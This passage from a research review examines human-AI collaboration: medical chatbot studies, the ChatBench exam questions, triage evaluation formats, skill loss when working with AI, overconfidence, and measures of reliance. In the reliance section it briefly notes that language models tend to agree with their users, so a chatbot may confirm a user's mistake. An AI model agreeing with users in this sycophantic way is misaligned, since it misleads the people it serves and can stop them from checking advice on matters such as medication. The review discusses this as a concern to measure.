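| Participant names a relevant condition at the end | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant picks the right course of action | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

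The models alone averaged 94.9% accuracy in naming relevant conditions and 56.3% in choosing the course of action. The control group, which had no chatbot, had 1.76 times higher odds of naming a relevant condition than the chatbot users, but still did so less than half the time. On the course of action, the chatbot groups did not differ significantly from the control group. Participants across all four groups chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the case was.

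Participants who used GPT-4o were nevertheless more likely than the control group to say they would recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answers disappeared

Bean and colleagues had the conversations as well as the final answers, so they could trace where the loss occurred. Averaged over the three models, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations. About 26 percentage points of the loss therefore occurred during the conversation, and at least another 34 occurred between the conversation and the participant's final answer.

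Missing information explains part of the earlier loss. The researchers read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the user's first message gave only part of the information needed to identify the condition. Only seven of those users mentioned further symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. One user with the gallstones scenario never told Command R+ where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

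The models also made mistakes of their own. In two transcripts, a model made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones after the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single unimportant phrase, such as "Saudi Arabia". Two people described the same terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light to GPT-4o, and it recommended emergency care in one conversation and lying down in a dark room in the other. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency, but only one of the two users had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, so a missing fact may be the cause here too.

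The later loss has more to do with how participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions at the end, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked from the models' suggestions at random, about 34% of their choices would have been correct, so their own judgement improved the list only slightly. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

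The scoring somewhat exaggerates this later loss. It accepted any list with at least one correct condition and didn't penalize wrong ones, so longer lists had a better chance, and participants kept theirs short. This also affects the comparison with the model alone if the models wrote longer lists than people did, but it affects the comparison with the control group much less, because everyone in the study filled in the same form.

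The final lists don't show why people dropped a correct suggestion. People may have misread, forgotten or disbelieved it, and finding out which requires testing what they understood.

The participants were also acting, whereas a person with a real headache can answer a follow-up question from experience but may also be frightened or in pain. The data date from August to October 2024, so all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. Their data give some reason for doubt, since a model could score above 80% on licensing-exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. Patients simulated by a language model did not reproduce the human results either.

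### The same comparison with exam questions

This problem is hard to study in medicine because symptoms are ambiguous and several answers may be defensible. *ChatBench*, by Chang and colleagues, instead uses 396 multiple-choice questions, each with one correct answer, from MMLU, a standard benchmark for language models. The questions cover physics, moral judgement, and three levels of maths. Participants answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B. Some went straight to the chatbot, and others wrote down their own answer first. Participants earned $5 plus ten cents for each correct answer.

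The dataset contains 7,336 conversations, including those from two pilots. The figures below come only from the main study. Those for people with a model cover only participants who went straight to the chatbot. When tested alone, the models received the full question and could answer in their own words.

| Subject | People alone | GPT-4o alone | People with GPT-4o | People alone | Llama alone | People with Llama |
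|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary maths | 78% | 99% | 92% | 81% | 88% | 86% |
| High-school maths | 41% | 85% | 70% | 45% | 64% | 62% |
| College maths | 28% | 73% | 52% | 40% | 41% | 46% |
| Physics | 55% | 97% | 84% | 46% | 62% | 67% |
| Moral judgement | 73% | 72% | 79% | 79% | 49% | 72% |

In maths and physics, people using GPT-4o scored well above people working alone but significantly below GPT-4o alone. People using Llama did about as well as Llama alone in those subjects. In moral judgement, where Llama did poorly, people using it did far better than the model alone but no better than people without it.

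The gap between the models also shrank when people used them. GPT-4o alone scored an average of 25 points higher than Llama, but people using GPT-4o scored only 9 points higher than people using Llama. A company choosing between the two by benchmark scores would therefore expect a much larger benefit than its users would get.

Chang and colleagues looked at questions that a model had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own, and found over 300 conversations in which someone using GPT-4o still got such a question wrong. According to an automated reading of the transcripts, GPT-4o gave the correct answer in only 36% of these conversations, no clear answer in 43%, and a wrong answer in 21%. In 69% of the conversations, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the question. Often the user had asked a related question and left out something essential, such as a number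 in a maths problem.

Most of these errors therefore arose before the right answer appeared, whereas the larger loss in the medical study came afterwards. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A maths reply usually ends in one answer that the user can copy, but a reply about symptoms typically offers two or three possibilities, most of them wrong, and the user needs some medical knowledge to choose between them.

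Chang and colleagues stopped participants from copying and pasting the question, which makes the loss larger than it might be elsewhere. They did so because people with a question of their own usually have it in their heads rather than in a file. That is reasonable for someone asking about a sore back, but a student with a worksheet would paste the text, so the score for the model alone is a better guide to how that student would do.

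The conversations helped far more often than they hurt. Among participants who wrote down their own answer first, 54% of wrong answers became right after they used the chatbot, and 10% of right answers became wrong.

### Is there a gain from working together?

Riedl and Weidmann (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion from the ChatBench data in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*. They used item response theory, a method from exam scoring, to analyse 11,008 answers from 667 people. The method estimates people's ability and the questions' difficulty together, so someone who happened to get hard questions does not look less able.

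A statistical model that gives each person two abilities, one for working alone (θ) and one for working with AI (κ), predicted unseen answers better than a version with a single ability per person. Among the people who answered the most questions alone, the two abilities had a correlation of 0.64, with a plausible range of 0.48 to 0.79. Even at the top of that range, solo ability leaves about 38% of the variation in κ unexplained (1 − 0.79² ≈ 0.38). The people who did best alone were likely to do best with AI too, but some people ranked differently in the two conditions.

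On average, Llama raised people's accuracy by 16 points and GPT-4o by 24. The weakest performers gained most, which narrowed the skill gap by roughly 59%. Riedl and Weidmann argue that people did more than adopt the models' answers, because they also improved on questions the model could not solve alone.

Riedl and Weidmann call these gains synergy, but the 16 and 24 points are uplift over people alone. Synergy in the stricter sense requires the pair to beat the model alone as well. They report that it did, with GPT-4o scoring 71% alone and Llama 39%. Those figures match the ChatBench scores for a test in which the model had to reply with a single letter, without writing out any reasoning. When the models could answer freely, as they do in a chat, GPT-4o scored 87% and Llama 64% across the 396 questions.

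People with GPT-4o scored about 78%, 7 points above the single-letter version of the model and 9 points below the free-answer version. People with Llama scored 69% to 73%, depending on whether they answered alone first, and beat even the free-answer version of Llama. The claim of synergy in average scores therefore holds for the weak model but not for the strong one. If the single-letter scores also determined which questions the models "could not solve", a model could solve some of those questions once it was allowed to write out its working.

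In Chang and colleagues' second pilot, too, most gains seem to have come through the model's answer. Of 66 cases in which someone went from a wrong answer to a right one, the new answer matched the chatbot's in 63. The user may still have contributed by asking the question in a way that led the model to the right answer. GPT-4o gave the correct answer in 49% of successful conversations about questions it almost always failed alone.

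The evidence that the two abilities are distinct is stronger than the evidence for synergy, but it is less clear what κ measures. Riedl and Weidmann scored users' messages for signs of perspective-taking, meaning attention to what the AI does and does not know, and found that these scores predicted κ but not solo skill. That fits the transcripts, in which people lost marks by leaving things out. But κ may also partly reflect patience, because participants could not paste, and those who retyped the whole question would tend to get better replies.

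Riedl and Weidmann also applied their method to an older experiment, in which 1,621 people saw an AI's recommendation and explanation but could not reply. They did better than people working alone when the AI was right, and worse on every question it got wrong. Conversation may have helped the ChatBench users resist the AI's errors, although the tasks and AI systems also differed.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on harder material, giving them complex biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, but the models alone often did better still. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have.

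Access to a model may have given no uplift in the medical study partly because Bean and colleagues' control group could look up common symptoms on a good public website. A novice with a specialised biology problem has no equivalent. Zhang and colleagues' participants also had far more time, and we can't tell from the two studies which difference mattered more.

### Would it help if the model asked more questions?

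If the man with the sore back didn't mention his daily aspirin, a pharmacist would probably ask what else he takes. Missing information therefore results as much from the chatbot's poor questioning as from the user's incomplete description, and designers can improve the questioning.

In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this with people who had real symptoms. They randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of a chatbot based on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. One version let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do. The other four gathered more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. Two of these followed questions from standard medical interviews, and two chose their own.

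The researchers checked the chatbot's top five diagnoses against those that participants later reported receiving from a healthcare provider. The four interviewing versions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the version that let the user lead, and each was individually more accurate than it. Accuracy was 77.5% with the standard questions and 72.1% with the chatbot's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot could evidently produce useful questions but did not ask enough of them unless instructed to.

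This is good evidence that better questioning reduces the loss at the start of a conversation. The study didn't measure the later loss, because the researchers scored the chatbot's list and not what users concluded from it. Breda and colleagues attribute the fall in Bean and colleagues' study largely to incomplete or inaccurate information from users. But in Bean and colleagues' own figures, more correct answers were lost after the model had mentioned them than before.

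Newer models still tend to give advice early. In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested three models in July 2026, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They wrote four cases that begin with a vague message and become more alarming. In one, the patient reports throwing up and suspects food poisoning. The patient later mentions having diabetes and skipping an insulin injection, which points to diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening emergency.

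In 9 of 12 runs, the first reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. Adding a short instruction to ask questions first reduced this to 0 of 12. Most of the original replies also contained questions, but a sick person may stop reading at the self-care advice.

The instruction did less to improve the content of the questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models asked about chronic illness or regular medicines without the instruction, and only one did with it. Hua and colleagues ran each case once per model and condition, with scripted patients, so their study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is or whether it would harm real users.

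### How the format of a test changes the result

The score for the model alone can also vary greatly with the test format, as a 2026 dispute over chatbots and emergencies shows. Ramaswamy and colleagues reported that ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health assistant, recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 51.6% of emergencies. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) objected in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test did not resemble a chat, because the model had to choose one of four letters, use only the information in the message and ask no questions.

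The headline figure was also based on few cases. Only four of the 60 written cases were unambiguous emergencies, two of asthma and two of diabetic ketoacidosis, and Ramaswamy and colleagues used 16 variants of each. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues put the basic version of all 60 cases to six other models in four formats:

| Format | Under-triage in the four emergencies | Acceptable answers in all 60 cases |
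|---|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter | 16.7% | 81.8% |
| Original wording, free answer | 35.4% | 80.6% |
| Patient's wording, free answer | 50.0% | 78.7% |
| Patient's wording, answer as a letter | 20.8% | 84.4% |

The overall scores changed by a few points, but under-triage in the emergencies ranged from 17% to 50%. When the case was in the patient's wording and the model could answer freely, all the errors were one step too low, at "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Many of these replies told the patient to be seen the same day, and to go to the emergency department if a home blood test was high or they couldn't do one. The language models that graded the replies had to reduce such a plan to one letter. Across all 60 cases, about 60% of the free answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had yet to check or report.

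This does not show that the chatbots are safe. The models wrote a new reply for each format, so the advice may have changed along with the scoring. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and each emergency rate comes from at most 48 replies. In an earlier version of the paper, they argued that natural conversation rescues the models' performance, but they now say their fuller data do not support this in general. In that earlier experiment, three models recognised an asthma emergency in every free answer but in no more than 24% of single-letter answers, the opposite of the pattern in the table.

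Whether free answers raise or lower accuracy also depends on the model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models on patients' messages. Free answers raised accuracy by 17 points in one model and lowered it by 10 and 7 points in the others, though the 7-point drop could be due to chance.

None of the four formats lets the patient reply, so none measures what would happen in a conversation. The Sheng paper recommends scripted answers to the model's questions, which would let a test score the advice at the end of the exchange instead of the first turn. The test would still score only the model's advice, not what a person decided to do.

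In the medical experiment with 1,298 people, the dispute makes the size of the gap between users and models less certain, because a different prompt or scoring rule might have changed the models' 94.9% score considerably. The dispute does not explain why people with chatbots did no better than the control group, since both groups answered the same questions and the researchers scored them the same way.

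## How can one tell whether a user has understood?

To learn why so many people in the medical experiment dropped a chatbot's correct suggestion, researchers would have to test them after the conversation, with the chatbot closed. They could ask people to recall the answer, explain it in their own words, apply it to a new case, or judge how well they did.

Suppose the chatbot told the man with the sore back to take his immediate-release aspirin first and wait at least 30 minutes before the ibuprofen, or eight hours before the aspirin if he ever took the ibuprofen first. The table shows how he might respond if he understood this and if he remembered only "half an hour apart".

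| Test | Question | If he understood | If he remembered "half an hour apart" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | What did the chatbot tell you to do? | "Aspirin first, then wait at least half an hour" | "Leave half an hour between them" |
| Explanation | How would you explain it to a friend? | "Ibuprofen can weaken the aspirin, so the aspirin needs a head start" | "You shouldn't take two tablets at once" |
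| Transfer | You took ibuprofen at 7 a.m. When can you take your aspirin? | "At 3 p.m." | "At 7.30" |
| Self-assessment | How many of those three answers were right? | "All three", which is correct | "All three", though none is fully right |

### Recall

In a recall test, users state the answer without looking back at the conversation, usually straight away and sometimes again later. The researcher scores each correct part. The man might earn one point for the order of the tablets and one for the interval, so an answer of "half an hour apart" would score one out of two.

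*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) used a similar scale, with 0 for no recall, 1 for partial recall and 2 for accurate recall. After a session of programming tasks, 55 students tried to recall a line of code they had submitted. Of the 26 who had worked without AI, 85% recalled a line accurately, compared with 48% of the 29 who had used it. At a later test, 4% of the students without AI and 41% of those with it could not recall any line. Yet the AI group did better on the tasks and finished the third task in about half the time.

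Recall is easy to score but is a weak sign of understanding. A student can remember a line of code without knowing what it does, or understand how a program works without remembering any of its lines. The students without AI had also written their code themselves, which probably made it easier to remember. And if the chatbot had given the man a plain yes, perfect recall would only mean he remembered a mistake. Researchers therefore need to compare what users recall with both the chatbot's answer and the correct one.

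### Explanation in the user's own words

An explanation test asks users to write or say what they learned, often as if to another person. The researcher lists in advance the points that a good explanation should contain, and two raters who don't know which group each user was in mark the explanations against the list. Kappa, the statistic used in PARADISE, can measure how well the raters agree.

Tech.co's *Yet Another Study Shows That AI Use Makes You Less Knowledgeable* describes an experiment of this type. Participants learned about a topic through either AI or Google and then wrote advice about it for a friend. The AI group wrote less detailed and less helpful advice, which suggests they learned less.

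The main difficulty is separating what users know from how they write. A shorter text may mean that the user knew less, or only that they made less effort. For the man with the sore back, "aspirin first, then wait half an hour" is better advice than a long paragraph that leaves out the order, so raters should reward the necessary points and ignore length. Users can also repeat the chatbot's phrases without understanding them. A follow-up question, such as why the order matters, is harder to answer by repetition.

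### Transfer to a new case

In a transfer test, the user works without the AI on a new problem that requires the same knowledge as the original. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe how to build one. They identify the skill the original problem requires, write a new problem that needs the same skill but has different details, and check that its answer is correct.

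They then compare three conditions. The student tries the new problem with no preparation, after attempting the original problem alone, or after attempting it with a teacher's help. Comparing the last two conditions separates the effect of the help from the effect of having seen a similar problem. They score each problem +1 if the student solves it only with the preparation, −1 if only without it, and 0 if the preparation makes no difference, then average the scores.

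Teo and colleagues used a small language model as the student, so they could run the same student in every condition. People cannot forget the help they have received, so a study with people would need to randomly assign them to separate groups.

The hardest choice is how different to make the new problem. It should differ enough that users can't solve it from memory, but not so much that it tests general ability. The question about ibuprofen at 7 a.m. is quite close to the original advice, because the man only has to add eight hours. A harder question would be what he should do if his aspirin had a special coating. A good answer would be that he can't rely on the chatbot's intervals and should ask a pharmacist.

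Several experiments have found that AI improves the work people hand in without improving what they can do afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes one with 117 participants in which ChatGPT raised essay scores but had no detectable effect on knowledge gained or transfer. It also describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved immediate performance but lowered later performance without AI by about 0.42 standard deviations on average. The drop occurred mainly among people who had asked for solutions rather than hints.

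*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles. Participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items per minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. This is weaker evidence of harm because participants chose whether to ask, and those who found the puzzles harder may have asked more often.

Some experiments found no loss. In *Studying the effect of AI Code Generators on Supporting Novice Learners* (2023), beginners who had practised with an early code generator did about as well as others on later tests without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), an experiment with 211 undergraduates, access to AI during study raised scores on a later test without AI by about 0.27 standard deviations, and a smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the test rules,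 and the gain fell to 0.15 when the researchers excluded those who admitted it.

How people used the AI may explain much of the disagreement. According to the review, the undergraduates who gained most had used AI to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had it. But students chose how to use it, so the more motivated ones may have asked for more explanations.

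### Programmers who finished the task but learned less

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) measured task performance and understanding in the same randomised experiment. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Both groups had written instructions and web search, and the 26 people in the AI group also had an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

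The assistant helped when judged by task completion. Everyone in the AI group finished the second task, while four of the 26 people in the control group did not. The two groups took about the same time on average (p = 0.39).

The quiz gave the opposite result, with the AI group scoring 4.15 points lower out of 27 (d = 0.738, p = 0.01). That is about 15% of the available points, although Shen and Tamkin give the difference as 17%. Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research, reports average scores of 50% with AI and 67% without.

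In the 14 questions, participants had to find errors in code, work out what code does, and explain the ideas behind the library. The quiz therefore tested more than recall, though it was close to the original tasks. The gap between the control group and the AI group was largest for finding errors. A likely reason is practice, since the typical participant ran into three errors during the tasks in the control group and only one in the AI group.

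Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the assistant:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
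| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Members of the last group got their code from the assistant, much like the people who delegated everything, but then used the assistant to check their own understanding. The group had only two people, so the 86% is very weak evidence. Participants also chose their own approach, so the table cannot show that asking questions caused the higher scores.

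The overall result is stronger because the researchers assigned participants to the two groups at random. But the study covered only one library, an assistant that is now old, and about an hour of work. Participants were paid a flat fee and told to work as fast as possible, so they had little reason to learn the library. People who needed the library for their job might have used the assistant differently.

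In the first pilot study, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and in the second, about 25% did so despite explicit instructions. Shen and Tamkin switched recruitment platforms and used screen recordings to check compliance. An online test of recall or transfer without such a check may measure the AI's knowledge rather than the user's.

### Do people know how well they did?

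To test self-assessment, researchers ask people how many questions they think they answered correctly and subtract the actual number. A positive result is an overestimate. Researchers can also ask for a confidence rating after each answer and calculate the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a person gave a higher rating to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance, and 1 means every right answer was rated higher than every wrong one. Both measures are useful because someone may estimate their total correctly without knowing which answers were wrong.

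*AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) used both. In the first study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the US Law School Admission Test using ChatGPT (GPT-4o). On average, they scored 13.0 but thought they had scored 16.5. The researchers compared them with 3,543 people from an earlier study who had averaged 9.5 without AI, and estimated that the tendency to overrate oneself was about twice as strong among the AI users.

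But the two samples came from different studies, so Fernandes and colleagues ran a second study with its own control group. They promised participants extra pay for accurate estimates to encourage them to take the question seriously.

| Second study | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 245 | 207 |
| Actual score out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Estimated score | 17.1 | 13.6 |
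| Overestimate | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| AUC of confidence ratings | 0.62 | 0.61 |

ChatGPT raised scores considerably (d = 1.18), but both groups overestimated themselves, and their self-assessments were about equally poor. The better-controlled study therefore does not support the headline of Aalto University's press release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the researchers excluded 43 of the 250 people in the control group and only five of the 250 in the AI group, mostly for finishing too quickly.

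The wording of the question also makes the estimates hard to interpret. Fernandes and colleagues asked AI users how many problems they had solved "using the AI", so an estimate of 17 may partly reflect faith in ChatGPT. Users were judging the joint result, which is little evidence of what they understood. In the first study, participants also guessed that they would have solved 11.6 problems without AI. That is about two more than the earlier sample solved, but nobody tested these participants without AI, so we don't know whether they were right.

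*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) explains why people may find it harder to judge their own competence when they use AI. People who work alone can judge their ability partly by the quality of their work. With AI, a beginner can produce work that looks like an expert's, so its quality is a much poorer guide to the beginner's ability.

The evidence on whether people notice how much they have learned is mixed. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the AI group correctly reported learning less than the control group. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an earlier study in which students who had practised with unrestricted access to a language model did not recognise that they did worse in a later exam without it. The undergraduates in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* made the opposite mistake. Their test scores rose with AI, but they did not rate their knowledge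 any higher. Researchers therefore can't correct self-assessments by assuming that AI users overrate what they learned.

### Judging one's own speed

People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) reports a trial by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects, and the researchers randomly allowed or barred AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Yet the developers thought AI had made them faster, as Bowley (2026) points out in *METR’s developer productivity research*.

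The slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025 and is out of date. In a later experiment, METR (2026) estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers from the original trial and by 4% for new recruits. The confidence intervals run from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase for the first group and from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase for the second, so both include no change. The true savings could be much higher, because some developers no longer wanted to work without AI and withheld the tasks they expected it to speed up most. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several AI agents on different tasks at once, which makes the time per task harder to interpret.

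The finding about self-assessment may outlast the finding of a slowdown. In a note on how it communicates its results, METR (2025) described "people are bad at estimating speedup from AI" as a much more robust conclusion than the slowdown. But the later experiment's estimates of task time do not show whether developers still misjudge their speed, or by how much. The trial is still a good reason to time people as well as ask them, though it is a poor guide to how fast programmers work with AI today.

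### A chatbot that explains another AI

Some chatbots are meant to help users understand an AI system's decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment at Delft University of Technology that tested whether they do. ("XAI" is short for explainable AI.) The 306 participants judged whether each of ten loan applicants was creditworthy, before and after seeing an AI's advice, which was right in seven cases.

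One group saw only the advice. A second could also use a dashboard to look up explanations, such as which facts about the applicant had most influenced the advice. A third got the same explanations from a scripted chatbot. A fourth used a version of that chatbot that compared the AI's reasons with the user's own. As a follow-up, the researchers added a fifth group, whose members could question a chatbot based on GPT-4 in their own words.

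| | Advice only | Dashboard | Scripted chatbot | Chatbot with comparison | GPT-4 chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% | 85% | 89% |
| Kept own correct answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 23% | 26% | 11% |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 64% | 63% |

All four explanation groups followed the AI's advice more often than the group that saw only the advice, including when the advice was wrong. The GPT-4 group was the most likely to give up a correct answer. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and every group did worse than the AI alone.

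Users' ratings of their own understanding did not differ significantly between the dashboard and the two scripted chatbots. Trust rose on only one of three scales, which measured whether the system seemed understandable and predictable. Scores on that scale were higher with the dashboard and the scripted chatbots than with advice alone, but no higher with a chatbot than with the dashboard. The other two scales, which measured the AI's reliability and general trust, did not change significantly. The abstract nevertheless reports better understanding and higher trust with the chatbot than with the dashboard.

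The researchers also measured understanding objectively, by asking participants to name the three facts that had most influenced their decision and comparing these with the AI's own ranking. The GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other three explanation groups. But the score partly measures agreement with the AI. A participant who saw that the AI gave too much weight to income, and therefore ignored income, would get a low score despite understanding the AI well.

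### Did users have an illusion of understanding?

He et al. suggest that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth, the tendency to believe that one understands how something works in more detail than one does. For example, many people feel that they know how a zip works until they have to describe how the teeth lock together. The usual test is to have people rate their understanding, write a step-by-step explanation, and then rate their understanding again. If the rating falls, trying to explain has exposed a gap in their understanding.

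The Delft experiment did not include this test, so the illusion is the researchers' interpretation of the results. Some of the data fit this interpretation. Participants who felt that the explanations had improved their understanding were more likely to abandon correct answers (correlation −0.29) and were no more accurate overall (0.05), as we would expect if the explanations had persuaded them without teaching them much.

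Participants with a stronger general tendency to trust automation rated their understanding higher and gave up correct answers more often, so this tendency could explain why the two occur together, without any illusion of understanding. The most direct evidence for an illusion would be a group with high perceived understanding and low actual understanding. The GPT-4 group had the lowest objective scores, but the researchers left it out of their main test of perceived understanding. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that explanations increased overreliance, but only suggestive evidence that an illusion was the cause.

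A better test would be easy to add. Participants could rate how well they understood the AI's decisions, explain one of them, predict the AI's decision about a new applicant, and then rate their understanding again. The prediction would also avoid the problem with the objective measure, because participants can predict a decision correctly even if they disagree with it.

### When users do not need to understand

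One objection to all these tests is that people delegate work so that they don't have to understand everything. A manager who uses accounting software doesn't need to know how to do the sums by hand. Similarly, if an assistant writes a program that works, it may not matter that the programmer scores poorly on a test of recalling the code.

Shen and Tamkin accept part of this argument. They left code-writing questions out of their quiz, partly because they expect that remembering the exact form of commands will matter less as AI tools spread. But they argue that people who supervise AI still need to read code, find errors in it and judge whether its design is suitable, since they remain responsible for the result. In their experiment, the gap was largest for finding errors, one of the skills a supervisor needs most.

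How much a user needs to understand depends on how the work is organised. If automatic tests and a second reviewer catch the errors, a programmer may need to know less about the software library they are using, and the number of faults that reach customers would be a better measure than a quiz score. Understanding matters more when nobody checks the output after the user.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), a study of competitive programmers, notes that two people can produce the same AI-assisted work while differing in the skill they have acquired. A school or employer that wants people to learn can't judge their skill from that work alone, so it needs to test them without AI.

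Finally, users need to understand advice that they have to carry out themselves. The man with the sore back doesn't need to know the biochemistry, but he does need to know the order in which to take his tablets, how far apart to take them, and that these rules apply only to immediate-release aspirin. A fair test would cover those points and let him consult the conversation if he would normally have it at hand. If he then said that he could take his aspirin at 7.30, half an hour after the ibuprofen, the chatbot would have failed him even though its answer was correct.

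## How is appropriate reliance calculated?

To judge whether someone relied on an AI appropriately, researchers need to know what the AI advised, whether the advice was right, and what the person would have done without it. Most studies find out what the person would have done by asking for their answer before showing them the advice.

### Eight possible outcomes

In the sequential protocol, the man with the sore back would first write down whether he thinks he can take ibuprofen with his aspirin, then read the chatbot's reply and answer again. Schemmer and colleagues borrowed this design from research on human advice, in which a "judge" hears from an "advisor" but makes the final decision.

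The participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, so there are eight combinations. The table applies them to an invented participant who answers 100 questions, each with two options. She gets 60 right on her own, and the AI gets 80 right. The last three columns show the three sets of names that Raees and Papangelis found for these outcomes in the literature.

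| First answer | AI's advice | Final answer | Questions | Traditional view | Schemmer and colleagues | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 50 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial reliance |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Under-reliance | Left out | Detrimental under-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Left out | Detrimental reliance |
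| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Appropriate reliance | Left out | Beneficial under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 21 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 9 | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 4 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
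| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 6 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

Her final score is 75 (50 + 21 + 4), which is 15 more than she managed alone but five fewer than the AI.

The traditional names depend only on the advice and the final answer, so the 50 shared right answers count as appropriate reliance and the 10 shared mistakes count as overreliance, even though the AI changed none of them. Schemmer and colleagues therefore leave out every question on which the first answer and the advice agree.

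Leaving out these questions matters because a chatbot that confirms a user's mistake may stop the user from checking it. If the man already believed that he could take both tablets together, a plain yes might be why he never asked a pharmacist. This may happen often, since language models tend to agree with their users, but Schemmer and colleagues' measure would not count it.

The dominance view, which Cabitza and colleagues proposed in 2023, keeps all eight outcomes and classifies the technology's influence on the person as beneficial or detrimental. Its terms can be confusing. When the participant gives up a wrong answer for the AI's right one, the term is "beneficial over-reliance", though most researchers would call it appropriate reliance. But the view is useful because it separates good changes from bad ones. The AI changed 27 of her answers, 21 for the better and 6 for the worse.

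*Assessing appropriate reliance* (Fregosi, Campagner and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring the AI's influence instead of the user's reliance. Its measures cover automation bias, in which people defer to the AI too readily, and conservatism bias, in which they stick too firmly to their own first answer. They also account for chance agreement between people and the AI.

The eight combinations work best for questions with two options. With five options, the participant might first choose A and the AI might choose B when the answer is C. The table would count this as a shared mistake because both answers are wrong, even though they differ and even if the AI then persuaded the participant to switch from A to B.

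### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure is the agreement fraction, the share of final answers that match the AI's:

Agreement fraction = final answers that match the AI / all answers = 87 / 100 = 87%

She and the AI agreed on 60 questions before she saw any advice, so her agreement fraction would have been 60% even if she had ignored the AI completely. A high agreement fraction therefore doesn't necessarily mean heavy reliance.

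The switch fraction avoids this problem by counting only the questions on which they disagreed at first:

Switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / initial disagreements = 27 / 40 = 67.5%

Neither fraction shows whether she was right to agree or to switch.

For numerical answers, researchers can use the weight of advice, which measures how far a person moves towards the AI's figure. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, used it when they asked people to estimate how many beans were in a jar. One of their jars held 403 chickpeas. Suppose someone first guesses 300, sees the AI suggest 400, and settles on 350:

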